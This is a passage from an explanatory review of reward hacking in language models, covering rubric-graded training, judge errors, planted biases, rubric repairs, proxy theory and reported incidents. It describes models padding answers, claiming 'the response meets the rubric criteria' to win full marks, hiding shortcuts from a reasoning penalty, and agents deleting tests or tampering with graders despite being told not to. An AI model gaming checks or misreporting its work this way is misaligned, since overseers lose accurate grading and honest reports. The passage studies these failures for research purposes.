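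Two comparisons distinguish the training judge's errors from flaws in the rubric. If the panel and the training judge apply the same rubric to the same answer and disagree, the judge has made an error. The rubric is flawed if the panel's models prefer one answer when they use it and the other when they don't.

For the first comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues identified, every 25 steps, the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. By the end, most of the model's apparent progress therefore came from the judge's errors. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. The true rates may be higher, because a criterion counted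 as wrongly credited only if the whole panel rejected it.

Results on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, support the panel's verdict. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, although its training scores were still rising. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Larger versions, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise in wrongly credited criteria when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

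Across the four runs, the judge wrongly credited more than 53,000 criteria. The errors were split roughly equally among three types: accepting one part of a multi-part criterion, inferring something the answer never stated, and accepting a related topic in place of the exact claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about one-seventh as many of these errors as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions.

Another result suggests that the model could often have met the criteria if it had been told what they were. The panel gave the untrained model an average of 0.25 out of 1 on the medical questions, and training with GPT-4o-mini raised this to at most 0.38. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in the prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75.

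### When the judges apply the rubric correctly

The second comparison used the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel's models applied the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

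| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weights may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that reward the absence of errors or unwanted material carried 8.6 per cent. Rubric writers can't list every way an answer might mislead, though they can easily list what a good one should contain.

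If no criterion covers a likely error, a model can raise its expected score by adding any sentence that might earn credit, just as it could by naming all four causes of a breakdown.

The trained model's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The share of presence-based criteria it met, by weight, rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence-based criteria fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can attach to almost any medical answer. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. The extra errors may therefore come mostly from making more claims.

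This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can learn a mismatch between its task and its grading loss. The same three models judged the answers with and without the rubric, so differences in the judges' ability can't explain why their preference reversed. The model in training never saw the rubric, so it need not have intended to exploit it. Someone who knew the rubric's weights could have predicted the direction of the change before training. Unlike the IFBench checking program, which covered a single constraint, these rubrics had about 26 criteria per question and were meant to describe a good answer in full.

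However, the judges without a rubric also had some criteria, because their prompt told them to rate conciseness and relevance, and to mark a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The experiment therefore compares two grading losses. A patient who wanted an exhaustive answer might disagree with these judges about conciseness, but few patients would disagree with them about factual correctness.

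The size of the decline also depends on the questions. On HealthBench, the same model's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Each setting had a single training run, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with more weight on avoiding errors, so they show only a correlation between the weights and the decline. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge cut the fall in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

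### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Random noise in the grades tends to average out over many answers, and uniform leniency leaves incentives unchanged. Biases do damage when they favour some answers for reasons unrelated to quality.

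To study such biases separately, Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately built them into the reward. One judge marked each answer normally, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words, warm closing phrases, praise of the answer itself and a fixed three-part layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model hacked the reward, and the total reward kept rising while the normal mark stalled or fell.

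The table shows when hacking began in each run. The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, and a ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. The last two columns give benchmark scores for the same task, using IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for health.

| Task | Rewarded feature | First step of hacking | Odds ratio | Score with the bonus | Score without it |
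|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

Hacking began earlier for features that were already common in good answers, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the model took longer to learn that it raised the reward. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it also held in runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Once hacking began, the three-part layout spread most slowly. Qwen3-4B could produce that layout only 66 per cent of the time when told to, compared with at least 95 per cent for the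 other features.

All six models scored lower on benchmarks than models trained without the bonus, which is harder to explain. A warm closing phrase takes up almost no space, so the best-scoring answer should be an excellent one that ends with such a phrase. Scores may have dropped because the bonus was large compared with ordinary differences in quality, so it often decided which answers training reinforced. If so, we can use the best-scoring answer to predict which feature a model will learn, but not how much quality it will lose during training.

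Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent to find the step at which hacking began from training logs. They gave it the requests, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the size or nature of the bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, proposed a feature that might have changed, counted how often it appeared and then narrowed down the step at which it became established. The best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. General coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read a few answers at fixed intervals missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained a hack, so the comparison doesn't measure how often each method raises a false alarm.

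### Claiming to have met the rubric

Self-praise can also raise a model's score when nobody has deliberately added a bonus for it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *OPD Before RL* while comparing two ways to prepare a model for rubric training. In the conventional method, the model first imitated complete answers from a larger "teacher" model, which had seen the rubric and was told to maximise its score. Reinforcement learning followed, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

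After 600 training steps on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2 per cent of the model's answers for claims that they were correct or complete. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the model described a derivation without giving one, said that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. An answer from the other training method contained formulas and scored 0.648.

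Wang, Shi and colleagues then regraded the flagged answers with the same judge and rubrics, but told the judge not to credit bare claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score for all 4,096 answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42, and to 0.40 after a check that the quotations contained real evidence. Only the 3,082 flagged answers were regraded, so their scores fell by more than half a point on average.

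This was mainly a fault in the judge, because changing its instructions, but not the criteria, halved the average mark. The fault also weakened the training signal. For 41.2 per cent of the questions, all eight of the model's answers received full marks under the rubric, so the marks could not favour a real derivation over a claim of one.

The other method used the same rubrics and judge but produced far fewer such claims. The teacher guided the model's word choices as the model wrote its own answers, instead of supplying complete answers to copy. The keyword search flagged 1.7 per cent of the resulting answers. Unsupported claims would have scored just as well for this model, but it did not learn to make them. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the conventional method may have taught the model to copy such claims from the teacher, and that reinforcement learning then made them more common.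 A model's earlier training can therefore affect whether it learns a behaviour that the grading loss rewards.

Changing the teacher's instructions did not remove the incentive. In another run of the conventional method, the teacher was told to write a complete answer, with no mention of maximising the score, but the trained model learned to write outlines instead. Asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, it listed points to discuss and examples to provide but supplied none of them, and the judge awarded 30 out of 30. After 896 steps, a search flagged 42.6 per cent of answers as possible outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

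### Attacking a rubric before training

One repair is to look for a rubric's loopholes before a model can learn them. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rubric Armor*, does this in up to seven rounds:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. A separate judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer much worse.
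3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An attacker could then add that Paris is in Asia and still get full marks. Adding a criterion that covers the location fixes this. RubricArmor addresses flaws in the rubric itself, namely missing and vague criteria.

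Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a language model gave the better answer the higher mark 70.1 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1 per cent. The best alternative, *Chasing the Tail* (2026), which focuses on distinguishing excellent answers from great ones, reached 74.0 per cent.

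The attack needed both a written answer and a deliberate defect. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8 per cent when it wrote answers without trying to include a defect. The average number of criteria in one set of tests rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement did not come from much longer rubrics.

When Yang, Zhang and colleagues used the rubrics to train three small models, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On a general chat benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B's win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 24.3 per cent with RubricArmor, 22.8 with *Chasing the Tail* and 18.2 with directly written rubrics. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, RubricArmor led the next-best method by only 0.3 points.

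These results show that the rubrics improved, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence about reward hacking is only indirect. Roy and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how easily a model can exploit a rubric. A more direct test would be to train a model for much longer and check whether its marks still matched the verdicts of judges who did not use the rubric.

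### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly ignore some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, without changing the rubric's wording. They grade all answers to the same request on the same remaining criteria, so the marks stay comparable. If a model learns a stock phrase that satisfies "well organised", the phrase earns credit only on steps that include that criterion.

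GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3-8B's outputs during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, provided an independent check. The table shows results on separate medical and science benchmarks, in per cent. The last column is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but Claude rejected.

| Training | Claude's highest score | Claude's average score, steps 400–600 | Wrongly credited criteria, steps 400–600 |
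|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medical, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with about half the criteria dropped. In medicine, dropping about 60 per cent of criteria worked slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Dropping criteria with similar meanings together helped by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, since a near-duplicate could no longer reward the same exploit. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs.

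This repair mainly addresses shortcuts that the training judge credits by mistake. It can't add a missing criterion, and it doesn't change which answer scores best. If a judge would give an empty answer full marks on the whole rubric, that answer also gets full marks on every part of it. Any benefit must come from making such answers harder to learn.

A simpler remedy is to stop the ordinary run at its peak. Based on the table, this would have given a better model than training with dropout to step 600. However, the peak is hard to recognise without a stronger judge.

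Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the prompt, have the model write an answer, and then measure the probability the model assigns to that answer given only the request. This measure rises as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's mark, while the training judge's mark kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

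But the signal depends on the same rubric used in training. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the signal kept improving until the last checkpoint, though by then judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. A developer can therefore use it to detect that the model is exploiting the judge, but not that the rubric leaves something out.

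## How much of reward hacking does the mismatch explain?

In a trivial sense, a mismatch explains every case of reward hacking, because if a system scores well and fails at the task, the grader by definition did not measure the task properly. The useful claim is that one can predict from the grading rule which way training will push a model, as with the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics. But other theories explain reward hacking without reference to an instruction, and in some well-known cases it is hard to find a grader.

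### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a *true reward*, which expresses what the designers want, with a *proxy*, which they use for training. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns. Two rewards are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

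$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that cleans a house whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, the rewards are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, leaving out the kitchen doesn't make the rewards hackable. The kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room, so the proxy never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one.

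The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, earns an average of 0.5 under both rewards. One that cleans only the kitchen, but does so every day, earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. The kitchen robot is therefore better under the true reward but worse under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy that distinguishes between policies is safe only if it ranks every pair as the true reward does, unless the true reward is the same for every policy. The result still holds when we consider only the policies that come close to maximising the proxy.

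If the system has a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random, safe proxies that differ from the true reward exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result, which can fail if the policies differ in only one respect. With two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes them either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses that ranking.

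These theorems cover far more than forecasts, but the definition of hackability also applies to scoring functions. Although squared error and QLIKE both have their lowest expected loss at the mean, they are a hackable pair because they rank the answers 2 and 10 to the repair question in opposite orders. This difference in ranking matters when training stops before a model reaches the requested answer.

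The result is too general to explain reward hacking, though. Almost every proxy is hackable, including the ones that cause no trouble, so we can't predict which behaviour a model will learn just from knowing that its proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They point out that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward ranks that behaviour too low. To make a prediction, we need some idea of which high-scoring behaviour training will find, and the best-scoring one is a reasonable first guess.

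*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also describes how a system that plans with a mistaken model of the world may choose the worse of two policies even when the reward is sound. The paper proves that for every such failure, some faulty reward would have reversed the ranking of the same two policies, so a bad choice alone doesn't show that the reward was at fault.

### Effort moves towards measured qualities

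Economists studied this problem in employment contracts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift effort from the hard-to-measure tasks to the easy-to-measure ones. George Baker showed in 1992 that incentive pay distorts work when the performance measure imperfectly tracks the employer's aim. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies these ideas to AI.

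In their model, an answer has several qualities and the grader measures only some of them. The system divides a fixed budget of effort between the qualities, with diminishing returns on each. The requester gives quality $i$ a weight $w_i$, and the grader gives each measured quality a weight $r_i$. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how far the system's behaviour follows the grader instead of the requester's own aims. The system then acts as if the weights were

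$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the grader measures quality } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the requester gives completeness and accuracy a weight of 1 each, while the grader measures only completeness, also with a weight of 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort available is 10 units.

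| $\lambda$ | Effort on completeness | Effort on accuracy | Value to the requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |

Wang and Huang prove that whenever $\lambda$ is above 0, unmeasured qualities never get more effort than the requester would want, and usually get less.

Part of this account restates the mismatch, since the grader's weights determine which answer scores best. But it also includes the effort needed to produce an answer. A forecaster can say "1" as easily as "4.4", but a language model that uses its limited space and computation to add more points has less left for checking them. This may help explain why factual correctness fell in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, even though the rubrics did not reward errors. The account also separates what a score rewards from how strongly a system responds to it,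 whereas forecasting theory assumes that the forecaster wants the best score.

Wang and Huang define a "distortion index", $\tilde{w}_i / w_i$, which developers could calculate before deployment to find the qualities most at risk. The index is useful, but their conclusion that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort doesn't follow, because only the comparison between indices matters. In the example with $\lambda = 0.5$, lowering the grader's weight on completeness to 0.8 gives completeness an index of 0.9. It still gets 7.6 units of effort, well above the ideal 5, because the index for accuracy is only 0.5.

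The second theorem concerns agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, meaning a way to do the job well or badly, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers at most 91 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100.

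A single test of the finished work could in principle cover all those interactions at once, but nobody knows how to make a real overall score respond to everything that matters. Wang and Huang object instead that a single score carries only one dimension of information and therefore leaves almost everything unmeasured. This objection is weak because the requester's objective in their own model is also a single number, and a score equal to it would cause no distortion.

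They also conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable system will do better by making its work harder to assess than by improving it. Once a system is that capable, adding more checks might not help.

### Predicting the grader instead of the truth

Sometimes a model knows more than its grader. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* whether developers can train such a model to report honestly on facts the developers can't observe. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most likely. The grader gives full marks to any answer that matches their own best guess.

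Suppose a model inspects cars and has to say whether the brakes are safe, but the grader can see only a warning light. In 5 per cent of the cars, the brakes have a hidden leak that the model can detect but that doesn't turn on the light. A model that honestly reports what it finds gets 95 per cent of the marks, while one that predicts the light gets all of them. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if a grader makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that always gets the best possible score must be simulating the grader.

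A model can exploit a grader's mistakes only if they are predictable. If the grader misread 5 per cent of the lights at random, and the light itself was always right, a model could do no better than to report the truth. Judges that give too much credit to disclaimers or self-praise make predictable mistakes, which a model can exploit.

This first theorem restates the mismatch. The instruction asks for the model's best guess about the brakes, while the grading loss rewards its best guess about the grader. In the second theorem, Friedl and colleagues also prove that if a training method considers only behaviour, and is indifferent between models that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the grader. For example, if none of the training cars has the hidden leak, the honest model and the one that predicts the light give the same answers and get full marks, so the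 score gives no reason to favour either. They differ only later, when a car with the leak arrives.

No choice of scoring function can fix this, because the grader made no errors in training. The obstacle is that Friedl and colleagues want a model to stay honest after the scoring stops, whereas a scoring rule only has to reward honesty while the forecaster is being scored. They cite Heinrich's proof that no score rewards reporting the mode, but their questions have discrete answers, so exact matching would work if the grader knew the truth.

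The theorem shows that dishonesty may result, but not how likely it is. Among models with the same score, real training methods are more likely to produce some than others, and the likelier ones might happen to be honest. Developers might also find ways to inspect a model's internal workings, in which case the theorem's assumptions would no longer hold.

### Cases that a grading rule could have predicted

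A Google training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) is a good example of the mismatch. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

One might have expected this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose honest work passes a task half the time and a shortcut passes 90 per cent of the time, with 1 point for a pass and a deduction of 0.6 for writing about a shortcut. Honest work then earns 0.5 points on average, an openly discussed shortcut earns 0.3 and a silent one earns 0.9. The penalty makes honest work score higher than an open shortcut, as the developers would have wanted, but a silent shortcut still scores highest. Google cites the episode as an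 example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model scored replies higher if they mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained on those scores began to bring up goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI then used their replies to train further models. Anyone who had compared the scores of replies with and without goblins could have predicted the direction of the change, but not its size.

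In a less obvious case, researchers trained models to detect pneumonia in chest scans, but the models learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Correct labels would not have prevented this, because a hospital's identity helped to predict the labels in the training data. As with the inspection model that had no hidden leaks in its training data, the instruction and the grading matched on every training case, and the failure appeared only when conditions changed.

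Retrieved answers are a different case. In June 2026 the software company Cursor used an auditing model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The auditing model classified 63 per cent of the successful attempts as finding a known solution instead of working one out. As with a stolen answer key, the benchmark probably accepted only programs its designers would consider correct, but it gave credit even when the model hadn't arrived at them as the designers intended.

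### Agents that cheat despite a clear instruction

The hardest cases for the theory are agents that alter tests or tamper with grading software after being told not to. Rogero reports that agents sometimes do this while mentioning the prohibition in their reasoning. The review reproduces a 2025 experiment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, varied the wording of a task on which models often cheated.

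| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| "Please do not reward hack" | 70% |
| A story that the work would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to avoid shortcuts | 70% |

The figures are all multiples of five, which suggests few attempts per prompt, so the differences between them may be due to chance. More importantly, no wording came close to stopping the behaviour.

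The mismatch predicts this in one respect, since changing the instruction doesn't change the grading rule and so leaves the best-scoring action the same. But the theory doesn't explain why a model that understands the instruction should follow the score instead. That explanation has to come from the model's training or its dispositions. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 grew more responsive to its grader during training, which is evidence of one such disposition.

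Tampering also breaks forecasting theory's assumption that the scoring function $S(x, y)$ stays fixed while the answerer chooses $x$. An agent that can edit its tests also chooses $S$, and its best move is to install a version that gives full marks to any answer. Replacing exact matching with squared error would not stop such an agent. Skalse and colleagues can treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking because their policies may include actions that affect the reward, but the results about means, medians and modes do not cover tampering.

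If the mismatch were the whole explanation, more capable models should cheat more, because they are better at finding the action that scores best. Two studies in Rogero's review found this pattern, each with an exception for one company's models, but a third found less reward hacking among more capable models. Differences in training, or in how hard each model found the tasks, could easily produce such mixed results.

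A training experiment at Anthropic suggests that the instruction matters more. Its researchers found that models which learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable made this other misconduct less likely. Training still rewarded the same conduct, but that conduct no longer contradicted the instruction. Disobedience may therefore cause some of the other misconduct, separately from the cheating itself. However, Rogero notes that researchers poorly understand why the method works and have found gaps in it.

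Nobody has sorted a representative sample of incidents by cause, so the fraction of reward hacking that the mismatch explains is unknown. Rogero's review collects notable cases, and spectacular ones are the most likely to attract attention. Padding answers because a rubric rewards length is less newsworthy than breaking into a server, but it may be much more common.

### Can a model hack a reward that it never receives?

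Some researchers object to calling the behaviour reward hacking because the models received no reward for their scores in METR's tests. Byrnes discussed this in 2025, when users were complaining that o3 lied and cheated, in *steve2152's Shortform* (Byrnes, 2019), a running thread of short notes. Byrnes defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning through strategies that the people who set up the reward did not want. o3 receives no such reward when a customer asks it to fix a program.

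Byrnes imagines a customer who writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat." and finds that o3 has deleted the tests. This violates the letter of the request as well as its spirit. Replying in the thread, Rauno Arike suggests keeping "reward hacking" for training and using "specification gaming" for any behaviour that satisfies a literal objective in an unintended way, including an objective in a prompt. Arike accepts that even under this broader definition, some of these cases are simply failures to follow instructions. Another participant, Kei, prefers a term that applies whether or not a score was used in training, because the behaviour looks the same either way.

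The dispute matters because the two usages suggest different causes. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which training reinforces unwanted behaviour, from "task gaming", in which a model cheats at a task someone describes to it. Either can occur without the other. A model can learn flattery from a reward that favours it without cheating at any task, and it can start to game tasks after reading documents about reward hacking or after training in which every outcome label was correct.

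METR takes a middle position. In a footnote quoted in a comment on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, it accepts that its tests give models no reward, but treats cheating on them as evidence that models learned to cheat for reward in training. That is plausible, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have linked some cheating by their models to reinforcement learning. Byrnes suggests another possibility: training with no loopholes could make a model so determined to succeed that it cheats when it gets stuck. A mismatch in the training grader would explain the cheating only in METR's account, and we can't tell from the cheating alone which account is right.

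### When the words miss the aim

A more basic objection is that people never write down everything they want. If so, a grader that matches the instruction perfectly may still reward the wrong thing. For example, the customer who asked for the expected repair time needed a replacement car for 10 days.

The theorem about proxies strengthens this objection. Skalse and colleagues suggest treating the reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning a room, as a proxy for everything its designers care about. The two will rank some behaviours in opposite orders, so the narrow reward is hackable even if it describes the task exactly. They infer that a reward risks being hacked unless it encodes broad human values, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition.

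The objection is correct, and no scoring function avoids it. But closing the gap between instruction and grader is still worthwhile, partly because it takes much less knowledge than finding out what the user needs but didn't state. Anyone who read the request and IFBench's checking program could see that the program didn't check most of the request, whereas somebody has to ask the customer to learn that they must not be without a car.

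Closing the gap between the stated task and the grading loss also makes it easier to notice a gap between what the customer asked for and what they needed. When the grader accepts only exact matches and the mechanic's answer of "1" leaves the customer stranded, either the request or the grading could be at fault. If the customer is still stranded when the grader uses squared error and the mechanic answers "4.4", the customer asked the wrong question.

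Counting unstated wishes as part of the instruction would let the theory explain more cases, but if every unmet wish counts, it can explain any failure after the fact and predict none. Language models are good at inferring such wishes, and a request to debug a program surely implies that the tests should stay in place. But Friedl and colleagues list four ways to understand even a plain question about an uncertain quantity, including as a request for its expected value and as a request for a best guess.

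A sensible limit is to include an unstated condition only if independent readers would list it before seeing any answers. Most programmers would list "don't delete the tests", but few people asked to report an expected repair time would guess that the customer needs a car until the tenth day.

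## How can the instruction and the grader be brought into agreement?

A requester who finds a mismatch can change the score, change the instruction, or tell the answerer how the scoring works. Gneiting describes two options for forecasts. The requester can name an elicitable summary, such as the mean, and grade it with a consistent score, or announce the score in advance and let the answerer find the best-scoring answer.

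### Naming the summary or disclosing the score

The two routes divide the work differently.

| | Name the summary | Disclose the score |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Decides which summary is useful | Fixes the score before asking |
| Grader | Chooses a score that is consistent for it | Applies the announced score |
| Answerer | Calculates the named summary | Works out which answer scores best |
| Main cost | Some summaries have no suitable score | The best-scoring answer may be useless |

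Disclosing the score removes the conflict between instruction and grader almost by definition, because the instruction becomes "do well on this score". But disclosure doesn't make the score a better measure, as Mr. Bayes's worthless forecasts under percentage error showed.

The grader can also ask for a full probability distribution and compute the summary that the score rewards itself. Gneiting shows that this turns any consistent score into a proper scoring rule, although any distribution with the same summary as the honest one gets the same score.

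Language models learn during training what scores well, even if no prompt mentions the score. A developer who asks for a summary therefore can't make up for an unsuitable score by keeping it secret from the model.

### When explaining a payment makes reports less truthful

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining a score can do harm even when the score already rewards honesty. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer would pick a red urn over a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and then asked how likely red was, so the correct answer was the number the students had just read.

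A student who reported probability $q$ that the urn was red won $8 with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if it was red and $1-q^2$ if it was blue. This is the Brier score converted into a lottery. An honest report gives the best overall chance of winning, so it should suit people whatever their attitude to risk. Danz and colleagues told every group that an accurate report was the best strategy, but varied how much they explained about the payment.

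| What students saw | False reports | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No payment details | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Payment details | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Payment details and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Each group had about 60 students and played ten rounds. Among students given the payment details, false reports tended to lie between the true chance and 50 per cent. The lottery odds may explain this. When the true chance of red is 80 per cent, an honest report wins 96 per cent of the time if the urn is red and 36 per cent if it is blue. Reporting 70 per cent changes these chances to 91 and 51 per cent. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84 to 83 per cent, so a student who dislikes the poor odds on blue may prefer to report 70 per cent.

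The calculator combined the two lotteries into one overall chance. Danz and colleagues used the differences between groups to attribute roughly 38 per cent of the false reports on uneven chances to the task itself, 25 per cent to difficulty combining the lotteries, and 37 per cent to other features of the incentives, such as the appeal of hedging.

Another group received no payment details at the start, but after each round it saw the chance of winning that its reports had earned. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. The original three economists conclude in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), that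 the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs discourage truthful reports.

This is evidence for naming the summary and saying little about the payment, at least with people. However, the students already had the right answer, so the payment's main benefit, making people think harder, couldn't show up. When the students had to update their beliefs after seeing balls drawn from the urn, payment details still pulled their reports towards the centre, but by less.

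The result should carry over to language models only in part. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards a higher average reward, so a trained model has no obvious reason to hedge as the students did, unless the training method distorts the reward. A model that only reads about a score in its prompt is more like the students, since it has to work out which answers score well. This may be why telling models about penalties for wrong answers affected them more clearly than telling them they would be scored by squared or absolute error. Danz and colleagues did not test models, so this is inference.

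They propose two checks on any scoring rule: whether people report more truthfully when the rule is explained to them, and whether most people pick the best option when they see the payoffs without the question. The lottery they tested failed both. A developer could run the same checks on a model before relying on a disclosed score.

### Asking for several predictions at once

A single summary hides how uncertain the answerer is, and many people find probabilities awkward to state. Eyting and Schmidt (2020), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, ask for three predictions of the same quantity instead:

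1. What is your prediction if guessing too low costs a third as much as guessing too high?
2. What is it if both errors cost the same?
3. What is it if guessing too high costs a third as much as guessing too low?

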